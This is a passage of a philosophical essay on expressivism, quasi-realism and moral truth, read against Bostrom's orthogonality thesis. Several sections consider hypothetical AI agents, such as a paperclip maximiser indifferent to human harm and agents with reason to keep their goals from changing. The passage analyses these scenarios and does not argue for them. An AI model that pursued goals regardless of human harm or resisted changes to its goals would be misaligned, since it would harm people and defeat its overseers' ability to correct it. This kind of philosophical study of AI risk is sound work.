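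Expressivism adds little to Humean psychology here, since an externalist who thinks that moral judgments are beliefs can reach the same conclusion from Humean psychology alone. Expressivism does make the missing Humean premise slightly easier to defend, though. Someone might think that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves even though ordinary beliefs never do. Expressivists deny that there are any moral beliefs, so they only have to defend Humean psychology for non-moral ones.

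### Doing without Hume

Bostrom wanted his thesis to hold even if Hume was wrong, so he offered three weaker assumptions, which could also support the thesis where expressivism doesn't. Two of them look rather different when applied to non-moral beliefs.

The appeal to overriding desires is stronger under expressivism. A moral realist can insist that moral beliefs would outweigh any competing desires, but an expressivist who thinks that understanding pain always brings some aversion to causing it has no similar reason to think the aversion must outweigh them.

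The suggestion that an intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs is less plausible when those beliefs are about pain than when they are about right and wrong. A system that has to predict what people will do can hardly remain ignorant of what hurts them. It might still know that burns make people scream and run without knowing what a burn feels like, so the suggestion could still be right, depending on how much a good predictor has to understand.

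Expressivism does not affect the possibility of a powerful system with nothing like human beliefs or desires, since that possibility never depended on whether the beliefs were moral.

### Orthogonality without expressivism

The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply expressivism either. An externalist moral realist can accept the thesis, and so can an error theorist, who thinks that moral judgments are beliefs and that all of them are false. Armstrong argues for his version of the thesis without relying on any theory of moral judgment.

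He represents a goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the goal. He considers AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which pursues whatever utility function its designer gives it. AIXI is at least as successful as any other agent, to within a fixed amount, but no computer could run it. Computable variants perform almost as well but need impractically large amounts of computing power.

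To get from there to a machine that could exist, Armstrong imagines giving such a super-agent some goal G and asking it to design a smaller agent that would pursue G in the real world. Anyone who thinks no efficient real-world agent could have goal G must say the super-agent would fail. They must also say the same of a human society with huge resources, a million years and a strong desire to build such an agent, and that no training or evolution could produce one. Armstrong finds this extraordinary and asks critics to name a goal for which these claims are true.

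He admits that they all follow from the original denial and merely illustrate how strong it is. A critic who was already sure that a wicked superintelligence is impossible could therefore accept them all. AIXI is more of a problem for the critic. The part of it that predicts the world is separate from the numbers it maximises, so it is hard to see how anything it learned could change its goal. The thesis concerns skill at prediction and planning, which AIXI has plenty of, so it doesn't help the critic to object that AIXI doesn't really understand anything.

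Armstrong also points out that people can put a lot of intelligence into goals that mean nothing to them. With a gun to your head, you would work hard at filing papers or putting sharks into tanks, and you would be as intelligent as before. He suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one system. A simple component checks whether some task is getting done and threatens to erase the rest of the system if it isn't, and an intelligent component that wants to survive does the task. The intelligent component's final goal is still survival, but the system as a whole would pursue the task without anyone having to persuade any part of it that the task was worthwhile.

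### What facts do to a hyperplan

Gibbard's theory might seem to give expressivists a proof of the missing premise. In the button example, pressing kills someone in world w1 and is harmless in w2. Hyperplan h1 rules out pressing where it kills, and h2 never rules out pressing. Before Maria makes up her mind about anything, all four pairs of a world and a hyperplan are open to her.

Now she learns that pressing the button kills. This removes (w2, h1) and (w2, h2) and leaves (w1, h1) and (w1, h2), so both hyperplans are still available. She could also learn the victim's name, how many children he has and how much pain he would feel. In a model with more worlds, each discovery would remove some worlds, but every remaining world would still be paired with both hyperplans.

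The result is quite general. Philosophers often model gaining information as ruling out possibilities, as Yalcin (2016) explains in *Expressivism by force*. Let W be the set of worlds and H the set of hyperplans. An undecided person starts with every pair in W × H. A purely descriptive judgment restricts the worlds to a set A but doesn't restrict the hyperplans, so it leaves A × H. A second such judgment, which restricts the worlds to B, leaves (A ∩ B) × H. However many she adds, each remaining world is still paired with every hyperplan in H. Complete descriptive knowledge leaves one world, paired with all of them.

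This is compatible with people changing their minds about what to do when they learn things. If Maria had already accepted "If pressing kills, it is ruled out", learning that it kills would leave her with h1 alone. But the discovery would eliminate h2 only because she had already decided against combining that plan with a world where pressing kills. Someone watching her might think the fact alone had changed her mind if she had accepted the conditional years earlier and never mentioned it.

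The model still doesn't prove that beliefs and goals are independent in real minds, because Gibbard builds that independence into it by pairing every world with every hyperplan. An expressivist who thinks that understanding pain brings opposition to causing it can agree that the pair of w1 and h2 is consistent, but still hold that no possible mind could fully grasp w1 and live by h2.

Morton's doubts about completed minds matter more here than they did for the logic of "if". He thinks many of our plans are reactions to our limitations, and we would make very different ones if we were less limited. Maria, for example, writes shopping lists because she forgets things. So we can't assume that a mind that knew everything could keep any plan we assign it.

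### The Tortoise and the will

Blackburn has an argument that doesn't rely on such a model. He gave it in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995), which borrows its characters from a short dialogue Lewis Carroll published a century earlier.

In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts the premises of a geometrical proof but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then adds the further premise that if all of these are true, the conclusion must be true, and the Tortoise again accepts it without drawing the conclusion. No number of extra premises will help, because a thinker still has to draw the conclusion, which is different from accepting another premise.

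Blackburn's Tortoise reasons the same way about what to do. Suppose Maria tells him that pressing the button will kill someone, and he agrees. She adds that this is a reason not to press it, and that rational agents act on their reasons. He agrees with that too, and asks whether he should press it. Unless his agreement already includes at least a slight inclination not to press it, each new principle only gives him something else to agree with. Blackburn concludes that fact and reason never settle the will on their own. Deliberation needs something else, such as a desire or a concern, to end in a decision.

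Philosophers who aren't expressivists can also find this persuasive. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) makes a similar point against Timothy Williamson, who thinks that we know many moral truths and that they don't depend on our minds. Clarke-Doane argues that even if Williamson is right, knowledge of what we ought to do "does not settle what to do" as long as we understand it as knowledge of a fact.

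But Carroll's Tortoise is an odd guide to intelligent machines, because he doesn't act intelligently. A creature that accepted premises but never drew conclusions couldn't predict anything. So although no premise can force an inference, any intelligent system has to make many inferences. A critic of the orthogonality thesis could similarly argue that although no fact can force the will by logic alone, a mind may have to respond to certain facts in certain ways to be intelligent at all.

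The critic is right about means and ends. An agent that wanted paperclips and knew it needed wire, but never tried to get any, would be a bad planner. It is much harder to show that an agent indifferent to human pain must also be a bad planner. The critic would have to find something that the agent fails to predict or bring about because of its indifference. Blackburn's argument doesn't prove that no such failure exists, but it does mean that the critic can't derive a goal from the facts by logic alone.

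### Eccentrics

Another way to support the missing premise is to describe an agent who knows the facts, reasons well and has an appalling goal, and see whether the description makes sense. The philosopher Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics", and Gibbard devised two of the best known.

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, Gibbard imagines a woman with anorexia who would rather starve to death than give up her thin figure. Real people with anorexia often have conflicting desires or false beliefs about their bodies, but Gibbard's character has neither. She knows she will die, and she accepts norms that require her to go on starving. In 1999 he added an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This character's only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He makes no mistakes about how to do it, and no part of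 him wishes he were different.

Neither description seems to contain a contradiction, but both are very short. It takes one sentence to say that Caligula's beliefs and aims fit together perfectly, and anyone who thinks such a mind is impossible will call that a mere assumption. Armstrong offers some support from real life. Humans have included saints, serial killers, self-cannibals and the many people who used to enjoy watching torture in public. He argues that a machine could have any goal that a human has ever had, since a digital copy of that person's brain would be enough. This makes Caligula less far-fetched, although actual sadists usually want other things as well.

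### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The eccentric whom philosophers have discussed most closely is Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He harms only himself. He has no theory about Tuesdays that would explain his indifference, and when Tuesday comes, he minds his pain as much as anyone would.

The blog post *examples of irrational desires* (2007) gives a natural reason for siding with Parfit against this man. His preference is arbitrary, since it treats like cases differently, and his desires would fit together better if he cared about Tuesdays too. That may be a fair criticism, but it doesn't imply that he contradicts himself. He can tell Tuesdays from Wednesdays, and he has a consistent policy for each.

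Street defended him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The philosopher Richard Chappell sets out her argument and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street first notes that the man's life would be strange if his preferences changed at midnight. On Monday he would arrange an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid some lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he would try to get out of it. He would almost be two people fighting over one body, and it might be unfair of the Monday man to do this to the Tuesday one.

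A clever enough Monday man would foresee this. Bostrom thinks almost any agent has a reason to keep its goals from changing, and the Monday man has that reason too. He can't easily stop his goals from changing at midnight, but he could pay the clinic to lock the doors. Greater intelligence would make him better at trapping his Tuesday self, but it wouldn't make him care about Tuesday.

Street's other version of the man, whom she calls Indy, has no such conflict, because he is still indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Street imagines that his species has evolved a weekly cycle, and that on Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. She suggests that he no longer seems so irrational when we imagine his life in detail.

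Chappell thinks that Indy seems sane only because he isn't really suffering on Tuesdays. If Indy were in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding the pain. His preferences may therefore follow a difference in how the pain feels rather than the day itself. To remove this difference, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine can make him suffer moderately on Wednesday or intensely on Tuesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, it would brainwash him to think it is Wednesday, so that his usual calm wouldn't protect him. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell says, he looks just as irrational as Parfit thought.

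This is a good objection to Street, but it doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis. The man who chooses intense suffering because it will fall on a Tuesday understands exactly what he is choosing. Chappell calls him irrational but doesn't suggest that such a person is impossible.

### What consistent plans exclude

Gibbard does place some limits on what an agent can coherently plan. An agent can't coherently plan two things it believes to be incompatible, and this limit caused the problem in Shea's case of Claire and her uncle. It also can't coherently plan to reach Paris while refusing every means of getting there. And a plan is useless if it rules out every option. For example, someone who insists on Paris over Cancun, Cancun over Rome and Rome over Paris would reject all three.

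Gibbard thinks that the meaning of "ought" also commits every planner to some more general claims. The main one is that two actions cannot differ in whether we ought to do them unless they also differ in some factual way. In *Convergence in Plan*, Schroeder (2018) compares such claims, as Gibbard's theory treats them, to truths of logic. Anyone who rejects them has misunderstood a word or failed to follow through on their own commitments. Schroeder doubts that the claim about factual differences has this status, and he doesn't think that moral claims like "It is wrong to torture people for fun" are guaranteed in this way. He writes that people who deny that moral claim are evil but "aren't linguistically mistaken".

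A paperclip maximiser that always takes the course of action it expects to produce the most paperclips would pass all of these tests, so nothing in its plans would be inconsistent. It ranks its options by number, so its ranking can't be circular. If two factories would produce equally many paperclips, it can use either. It compares whole courses of action, so it never plans to do two things that it knows are incompatible. It also takes the steps its plan requires, such as buying the wire. And it reaches the same verdict about any two situations that are factually alike, because the expected number of paperclips is the same in both.

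The machine can also judge coherently what other people ought to do. On Gibbard's theory, to judge what Maria ought to do is to plan for being in exactly her circumstances. Suppose the machine is coming to turn her car into paperclips. Its plan for being Maria is to hand over the keys. Maria would hate to do that, but the machine can count her hatred among the circumstances it is planning for, and it is not contradictory to plan to act against a desire you would have at the time.

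A stricter account of consistency might exclude more. Shea discusses a theory by Alisabeth Ayars, who thinks that to judge that Bob should do something is to decide that *Bob* do it, rather than to plan what to do in his position. A person's decisions about what different people should do must therefore be achievable together. Ayars uses this requirement to argue that rational egoism, roughly the view that everyone ought to pursue their own interests, is incoherent. If two egoists want the same job, an observer who thinks that each ought to get it has decided on something impossible. A critic of the orthogonality thesis would welcome results like this, because consistency alone would then count against a selfish way of life.

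Shea argues that Ayars's requirement is too strong. For example, Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt, whose nursing home allows only one visitor, but he has selfishly booked a luxury holiday instead. We can think that Bob ought to visit and also that, since he won't, his sister Ann ought to, although they can't both go. Even if Ayars is right, her requirement poses little problem for the maximiser. It would decide that everyone should help to make as many paperclips as possible, and they could all do that together. The requirement causes trouble for people whose goals conflict, but it doesn't rule out a terrible goal that is the same for everyone.

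The machine might not make normative judgments at all. An addict can pursue a drug without thinking that he ought to, and a machine could pursue paperclips without having what Gibbard would count as a view about what to do. In that case, requirements on normative judgments would not apply to it, and its plans would only have to fit together well enough to work.

### Possible, coherent and permitted

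People who ask whether a goal is open to an intelligent agent may be asking whether an agent with that goal could exist, whether the agent's beliefs and plans would be coherent, or whether it would be rationally or morally permissible for the agent to pursue the goal. Much confusion about expressivism and orthogonality comes from treating these as one question.

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents could exist, and that is a separate question from which goals are coherent. Many people have had inconsistent plans, and some coherent goals are ones no intelligent agent could have. Armstrong gives the example of a goal so complicated that describing it would take five planets' worth of material. Such a goal need not be contradictory, but no agent could use it to make decisions. The hyperplans and the eccentrics are mainly evidence about coherence. They support the orthogonality thesis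 only if we also assume that, for any coherent goal that is not too complicated, some intelligent agent could have it, which is another form of the missing premise.

Whether it is all right for an agent to pursue a goal is a normative question, and an expressivist can answer it like anyone else. On Gibbard's 1990 account, someone who calls it irrational to value paperclips above human lives expresses acceptance of norms that forbid it. An expressivist who accepts those norms can sincerely call it irrational. She can also say that a paperclip maximiser is possible and that its plans are consistent, because neither claim conflicts with her norms.

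Bostrom leaves such verdicts out of his definition of intelligence because he wants to predict what different systems would do. A machine could fail every test of rationality that philosophers care about and still be very powerful.

Blackburn (2013), in *A Majestade da Razão*, the Portuguese version of his essay "The Majesty of Reason", treats talk of reasons in a similar way. To say that one thing is a reason for another is to endorse letting your mind move from the first to the second. If Sally is scratching a blackboard and the noise distresses Molly, Molly's distress is a reason for Sally to stop, even if Sally hasn't noticed it, or has noticed and is enjoying herself. When we say this, we praise the change of mind that would lead her to stop.

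Blackburn applies this to a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man regularly abuses his wife, and nothing he cares about would lead him to stop, however carefully he thought it over. Williams found it hard to say that such a man has a reason to stop. Blackburn thinks the man has an excellent reason, but his mind may be too corrupt to respond to it. He thinks it would be nice to believe that everyone can respond to every good reason, but that our talk of reasons doesn't depend on that belief. The paperclip maximiser could be like this man. People might truthfully tell it that it has every reason to spare them, and its behaviour might not change at all.

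If an agent's values can end up anywhere, some readers may worry that nobody can say they have ended up in the wrong place. Joe Carlsmith raises a similar worry in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* about the idea that the truth about what to value is whatever you would accept at the end of your own reflection. On that view, if your reflection ended at "maximize bricks!", maximising bricks would be the right thing to do. Expressivists don't have to accept this. Their theory is about what people are doing when they call something right, and it doesn't require them to call a goal right because somebody reached it through reflection. An expressivist can say that the brick maximiser thought long and carefully and arrived at a dreadful goal. If she also wants to say that it has missed a moral truth, she will need to explain what she means by "truth".

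## How can an expressivist speak of moral truth and moral knowledge?

Ayer avoided this question by denying that moral sentences are true or false. That position is hard to maintain, because anyone who thinks the brick maximiser's goal is dreadful will also want to say that it is *true* that the goal is dreadful, and that the goal would be no better if everyone approved of it. Quasi-realists try to show that expressivists can sincerely say both things.

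The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectivism and Quasi-realism* describes quasi-realism as a programme rather than a position, and reports that Blackburn sees two ways to carry it out. On the "slow track", a quasi-realist takes realist-sounding ways of talking one at a time and works out what attitude each expresses, as Blackburn did with "if". On the "fast track", the quasi-realist first shows that moral sentences can be true or false, and hopes that the other ways of talking will then need no separate explanation. Blackburn uses both, because work on the slow track makes the fast track more secure.

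### What "true" adds

The fast track relies on minimalism about truth, the view that to say a sentence is true adds nothing substantial to asserting the sentence. Someone who says "It is true that grass is green" tells you no more about grass than someone who says "Grass is green". The word "true" is still useful, since it lets people agree with things without repeating them, as in "Everything my grandmother told me about money is true." But according to minimalists, there is nothing more to truth than this pattern:

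"Grass is green" is true if and only if grass is green.

The pattern also applies to "Cruelty is wrong". Expressivists think that a person who says this expresses disapproval of cruelty. If minimalism is right, a person who says "It is true that cruelty is wrong" expresses the same disapproval, so an expressivist who disapproves of cruelty can say it sincerely. The same goes for "It is a fact that cruelty is wrong".

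*Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) describes how quasi-realists extend the idea to belief and properties. They hold that a sentence expresses a belief if and only if it can be true, and that a thing has a property if and only if a true sentence ascribes that property to it. So they can say that cruelty has the property of being wrong, and that Maria believes cruelty is wrong. They use "belief" in the minimal sense of whatever a sincere assertion expresses, not in the sense of a state whose function is to represent the world.

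Minimalism also explains why people don't call both sides of a moral dispute true. Suppose Fred thinks that lying is wrong and Susan thinks that it isn't. To call both judgments true, Fred would have to disapprove of lying and tolerate it at the same time.

In *An Ethical Dialogue*, Blackburn has his realist ask where truth comes in. The quasi-realist asks him to name an issue, such as whether people must give a certain share of their income to charity. If we decide that they must, we think it is true that they must, and if we can't decide, we don't know what the truth is. The quasi-realist adds, "There is no further question of truth", although deciding the issue may be very hard. Someone who says that each side has its own truth about whether people must give ten per cent has only avoided deciding.

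A realist might object that what we *think* is true may not be true. The quasi-realist can agree, because people change their minds about charity and often think their earlier views were wrong. But when I ask whether my current view of charity is true, I am asking whether I should change my mind about giving. To answer that, I have to think again about charity rather than about truth.

Minimalism does not solve the Frege-Geach problem by itself, as James Dreier showed in 1996. He invented the word "hiyo" so that saying "Bob is hiyo" is a way of calling out "Hey, Bob!" Nobody can make sense of "If there is a dingo nearby, then Bob is hiyo," even though "Bob is hiyo" looks like a description and a careless minimalist might conclude that it can be true. An expressivist therefore still needs the slow track to explain what moral sentences mean in conditionals.

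### If everyone approved of cruelty

Most people think that cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it. This seems to be a problem for expressivists, who appear to have only people's attitudes to explain why cruelty is wrong. The problem goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

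Berker (2020), in *Quasi-Dependence*, divides Blackburn's answer, which Gibbard shares, into four steps:

1. "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" means the same as "If we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong."
2. The expressivist's account of "if" tells us what state of mind this second sentence expresses.
3. The expressivist's account of "not" tells us what state of mind a person expresses by denying it.
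4. The sentence and its denial are both moral claims, so an expressivist can choose between them on moral grounds. Blackburn finds the sentence repugnant and denies it.

Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, describes the attitudes involved. People tend to endorse moral views that come from sympathy, for example, and to reject those that come from fear, prejudice or fickle habit. To say that wrongness depends on our disapproval is to endorse forming moral views by checking our own reactions. A man who did this would decide whether he may kick a dog by checking whether he still minds, without considering the dog. If he stopped minding, he would think that kicking dogs had become all right. People who say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it are rejecting this way of forming moral views.

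When Maria imagines a future in which everybody enjoys dogfights, she judges it by the attitudes she has now, and the dogs in it suffer as much as any others. She can admit that if she grew up there, she would judge differently. As Sinclair points out, this shows only that her moral *judgments* depend on her attitudes. It doesn't follow that the judgments she would make there would be as good as her present ones.

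Berker reports that most critics have attacked the fourth step. They agree that "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" is repugnant as a moral claim, but they think it can also be read as a claim about morality, and that expressivists have to accept it on that reading. Sinclair replies that expressivism is a theory of judgment and not of value. It explains what it is to judge an act wrong and leaves open what makes acts wrong. Similarly, a psychologist who explained people's beliefs about dinosaurs by what happens in their brains would not be saying that dinosaurs depended on brains.

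The critic can answer that a full explanation of beliefs about dinosaurs also mentions dinosaurs, whereas the expressivist can explain moral judgments without mentioning wrongness. That difference is real, but it doesn't follow that wrongness depends on our attitudes, since an explanation that leaves out wrongness doesn't specify what wrongness depends on.

Carrie Jenkins put the worry more precisely in 2005 by separating what it takes for something to be wrong from what it *is* for it to be wrong. In Sinclair's example, singing about a goblin may be what it takes for the television character Blackadder to be funny, but his being funny consists in making us laugh. Likewise, even if causing pain is what it takes for an act to be wrong, perhaps its being wrong consists in our disapproving of it.

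Sinclair doubts that ordinary speakers have any view about what it "is" for an act to be wrong, so he doesn't think a quasi-realist has to supply one. He does suggest, though, that for an act to be wrong is, roughly, for moral disapproval of it to be warranted by the standards of a practice through which people co-ordinate their attitudes and actions. This seems less safe than declining to answer. If "warranted" just describes how the practice works, then wrongness depends on a human practice after all. If it doesn't, then calling the disapproval warranted is another moral judgment, and Jenkins could ask her question again.

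Nick Zangwill objected in 1994 that the claim that morality is independent of our opinions is not an ordinary moral claim. Anyone who seriously thought that acts were wrong whenever he judged them so would seem to have misunderstood the word "wrong", whereas a person can hold a repugnant moral view without misunderstanding any words. Sinclair answers with the example of Freddy, who calls actions "blad" when he disapproves of them and thinks he is right to disapprove just because he does. If someone asks Freddy why kicking dogs is blad, he can only say that he thinks it is or that he disapproves of it, and neither gives anyone else a reason to join him. Freddy therefore can't use "blad" to persuade other people to share his disapproval. Sinclair thinks that moral words exist to persuade people to share our attitudes, so anyone who uses them properly must treat their correct application as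 independent of his own opinion. On this account, the claim that morality is independent of our opinions can be both a moral commitment and a condition of understanding moral words.

### The trouble with "because"

Berker thinks that Blackburn goes wrong at the first step, before any of these objections arise, by treating "because" sentences as "if" sentences. Suppose that we are required to do whatever maximises happiness, and that a certain act does so. Then if the act didn't maximise happiness, it wouldn't be required, and if it weren't required, it wouldn't maximise happiness. Yet the act is required because it maximises happiness, not the other way round. The "if" sentences are true in both directions and the "because" sentence in only one, so they can't mean the same.

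He suggests a repair. People hold attitudes for reasons, so one state of mind can be the basis of another. On his proposal, someone who says "Kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain" expresses disapproval of kicking dogs based on a belief that it causes them pain. Someone who says "Kicking dogs is wrong because I disapprove of it" would express disapproval based on their own disapproval. A quasi-realist doesn't disapprove on that basis and can condemn people who do, so Blackburn's moral reply still works.

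The repair answers only half of the *Euthyphro* question. A realist also wants to say, "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong." On Blackburn's view, believing that kicking dogs is wrong is just disapproving of it. If only states of mind can be the basis of an attitude, the sentence seems to mean "I disapprove of kicking dogs because I disapprove of it", which is clearly not what the speaker meant. Berker also considers the view that attitudes rest on propositions rather than states of mind, and reaches much the same conclusion.

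Gibbard and the philosopher Gideon Rosen both suggested to Berker in conversation that we should not say this, and should mention the dog's pain instead. That is good advice for many conversations, but Berker replies that expressivists still have to say what the sentence would mean, even if nobody should utter it. His objection remains serious, and the sentence matters a good deal for the orthogonality thesis because it describes wrongness as producing the attitude.

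### Knowing that something is wrong

The realist in Blackburn's dialogue asks about knowledge as well as truth. He thinks we know moral truths by reason, as we know mathematical truths. In reply, the quasi-realist mentions knowledge only in passing, when he says that people who can't make up their minds don't know where the truth lies. But making up one's mind isn't enough for knowledge. Suppose Maria's uncle thinks it is wrong to beat dogs because he read it in his horoscope. Maria agrees with him, but she would not say that he *knows* it.

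The example suggests that to say someone knows an act is wrong is to share their verdict and also to endorse the way they reached it. Blackburn develops this idea in *Ruling Passions* and elsewhere by considering how people's moral outlooks can improve, as when they learn more, imagine other lives more vividly or become less selfish. Someone who claims to know that cruelty is wrong rules out that any such improvement would overturn that verdict. Someone who says "I think eating meat is wrong, but I could be mistaken" accepts that an improvement might change their mind.

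Streumer offers quasi-realists a similar reading of "I could be mistaken", on which it expresses approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval in response to new information. Blackburn's version covers more, because people can become kinder or more imaginative without learning new facts.

What counts as an improvement depends on the values of the person judging. A torturer who found himself growing squeamish might think he was getting worse. A realist may complain that this makes moral knowledge circular, since people use their moral views to decide which moral views to trust. The quasi-realist can reply that beliefs about the world are in the same position, because scientists rely on some beliefs when they test others. The comparison is only partly fair, because scientists can also see whether their predictions come out right, and no similar test would show the torturer that squeamishness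 was an improvement.

Gibbard's account in *Thinking How to Live* gives trust a larger role. To credit someone with knowledge of what to do is, roughly, to plan to rely on their judgment. Suppose Maria can't decide whether to tell a dying friend some bad news about his business. Her sister, who has worked in a hospice for years, thinks she should tell him. If Maria thinks her sister knows what to do in such cases, she plans to go by her sister's judgment, even if she can't yet see the reasons herself. She doesn't plan to rely on her uncle, who consults his horoscope, even though she agrees with him about some things.

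The accounts can give different results. Maria might sensibly rely on her sister while thinking that a wiser person might occasionally correct her sister. That seems enough for knowledge on Gibbard's account, but Blackburn would want Maria to rule out the possibility of correction. Gibbard's account fits how people take advice, and Blackburn's fits how firmly they claim to know that cruelty is wrong.

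On both accounts, someone who calls something moral knowledge is partly making a normative judgment of their own. Knowing everything a machine could predict would therefore not be enough to tell us whether it had moral knowledge. We would also have to decide whether we agreed with its verdicts and trusted how it reached them.

### Creeping minimalism

By this stage, the quasi-realist says that there are moral truths, that people know some of them, and that these truths would hold whatever anyone thought. Realists used to set themselves apart by making these claims. Some realists have also moved towards quasi-realism. *Are There Moral Truths?* (Streumer 2020) calls them quietists. They believe in moral properties that no empirical investigation could discover but, like quasi-realists, they say that the truth of "Euthanasia is permissible" is enough for euthanasia to have the property of being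 permissible.

Once minimalists have dealt with "true", they can go on to "fact", "property" and "belief", until no word seems to be left for stating the disagreement between realists and expressivists. Dreier called this the problem of "creeping minimalism" in 2004. His solution was to look at what each side uses to explain moral thought. According to Golub's summary in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism*, realists explain what it is to have a normative belief by appealing to normative facts and properties, while expressivists appeal to attitudes that resemble desires.

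To explain what it is for Maria to think that cruelty is wrong, a realist will say that she has a belief about the property of wrongness. An expressivist will describe her disapproval and what it leads her to do, without mentioning wrongness. The expressivist may also say that cruelty is wrong and that Maria's belief is true, but these remarks play no part in explaining Maria's state of mind.

Error theorists complicate Dreier's solution. They don't think there are any moral facts, so they can't use them to explain what Maria thinks, yet they are not expressivists. Simpson (2020), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, calls the solution "almost correct" and amends it. His version distinguishes expressivists by their leaving representation out of the explanation. Error theorists include it, because they say that Maria's thought represents cruelty as having a property that nothing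 has.

Minimalists may extend their account to "represents" as well, and say that Maria's thought represents cruelty as wrong simply because she thinks that cruelty is wrong. The difference would remain, because Simpson's test depends on whether expressivists need the word "represents" to explain what Maria's thought is, not on whether they may use it.

Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, suspects that the name "quasi-realism" covers two projects. He calls the metaethical one "conciliatory expressivism" and keeps the name "quasi-realism" for the other, which he regards as a normative view in its own right. If he is right, quasi-realists could agree with realists on every moral question and still have a different theory of moral thought.

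Streumer looks for the remaining difference elsewhere. Suppose that allowing euthanasia maximises happiness, that this property regulates how everyone uses the word "permissible", and that everyone approves of whatever has it. Naturalist realists, who think that we can discover moral properties empirically, say that this is enough to make it true that euthanasia is permissible. Most non-naturalist realists say that euthanasia must also have a further, non-natural property. Error theorists agree that it would need one, but say that no such property exists.

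Streumer finds it unclear what quasi-realists should say. If they say that happiness and general approval are enough to make euthanasia permissible, realists will accuse them of giving up on the objectivity of morality. If they say that a further property is needed, they face the problems of believing in one. Blackburn would probably reject the choice, because saying that happiness and general approval are enough is itself a moral view about euthanasia, which people who think it is always wrong will deny. This answer is consistent with the rest of his theory, but it won't satisfy anyone who meant to ask about what exists.

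### Is it all make-believe?

The philosopher David Lewis thought there was a simpler way to tell the two sides apart. In his essay for Kalderon's collection *Fictionalism in Metaphysics* (2005), he supposes that Blackburn has succeeded completely and can repeat everything a realist says. Any difference in what the two sides say must then be something that only the quasi-realist says, and Lewis finds it in the reasons Blackburn gives for his project.

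Lewis thinks quasi-realism is a form of fictionalism, in which people keep talking as if moral realism were true without believing it. If a speaker begins with "I shall say much that I do not believe, starting now", she is not asserting what she says next, even if she solemnly insists that eating people is really, objectively wrong. Lewis thinks Blackburn makes a similar disclaimer when he endorses projectivism, the view that our moral attitudes come from us and are not responses to moral properties that we detect. On Lewis's account, everything realist-sounding that Blackburn says afterwards is therefore a pretence.

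Blackburn replied in the same volume that he has nothing to pretend. A fictionalist who says "Eating people is wrong" thinks the sentence is strictly untrue and says it anyway. Blackburn thinks it expresses an attitude, and he has that attitude. Jenkins added in 2006 that Lewis seemed to assume that people must either believe in moral facts of the realist's kind or pretend there are some, whereas expressivists deny that people do either.

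Schwarz, in *Lewis on Quasi-Realism*, thinks these replies miss the point, because Lewis was talking about a piece of theory, not sentences like "Eating people is wrong". The theory, which Lewis took to be the realist's characteristic mistake, is that there are properties we can detect and that "inevitably" evoke attitudes for or against whatever has them. Quasi-realists already say that eating people has the property of being wrong, that we can recognise wrongness, and that anyone who recognises it is inevitably against it. Schwarz asks whether these claims entail the realist's theory. If they do, Blackburn is committed to the claim he set out to avoid, and may have to treat it as make-believe.

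A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that Blackburn wants only to keep ordinary moral talk and can refuse to draw theoretical conclusions from it. Schwarz answered that the inference looks valid, and that Blackburn has worked hard elsewhere to preserve inferences that look valid.

But the inference seems to go wrong at the word "evoke". The realist in Lewis's essay thinks that people detect wrongness and that this produces an attitude in them. For an expressivist, recognising that an act is wrong partly consists in being against it, so the recognition can't produce the opposition. Blackburn can therefore accept that everyone who recognises wrongness is against it but deny that wrongness evokes their opposition. He doesn't need to pretend, and he and the realist still disagree about what explains what, much as Dreier said. The motivating belief objection also needs a claim very close to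 the one Blackburn rejects, because it relies on a system being moved by the moral truths it discovers.

### Realists who copy the quasi-realists

Streumer doubts that the disagreement matters much. He considers reductive realists, who think that moral properties are descriptive, and deliberately starts with a crude version of their view. On this version, someone who calls lying wrong ascribes to it the property of being disapproved of by the speaker. This sounds hopeless, because when Fred calls lying wrong and Susan denies it, both seem to be telling the truth.

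Streumer's reductive realists save their view by copying the quasi-realists. Quasi-realists say that a claim expresses an attitude, whereas these reductive realists say that it ascribes the property of being something towards which the speaker has that attitude.

| Claim | Attitude that quasi-realists take it to express | Property that reductive realists take it to ascribe to lying |
|---|---|---|
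| "We could be mistaken about whether lying is wrong." | Approval of being willing to revise one's disapproval in response to new information | Being such that the speaker approves of being willing to revise their disapproval of it |
| "If one person thinks lying is wrong and another thinks it is right, at least one of them is mistaken." | Disapproval of people reacting in opposite ways to the same facts | Being such that the speaker disapproves of people reacting to it in opposite ways |
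| "Lying would be wrong even if we didn't think so." | Disapproval of lying even in circumstances where we don't disapprove of it | Being such that the speaker disapproves of it even in those circumstances |

They then take the relevant disapproval to be that of the person assessing a judgment, not the person making it. When Fred considers whether Susan's judgment is true, he compares it with his own attitude to lying and calls it false. Susan likewise compares his judgment with her own attitude and calls it false. Each says what a quasi-realist in their position would say.

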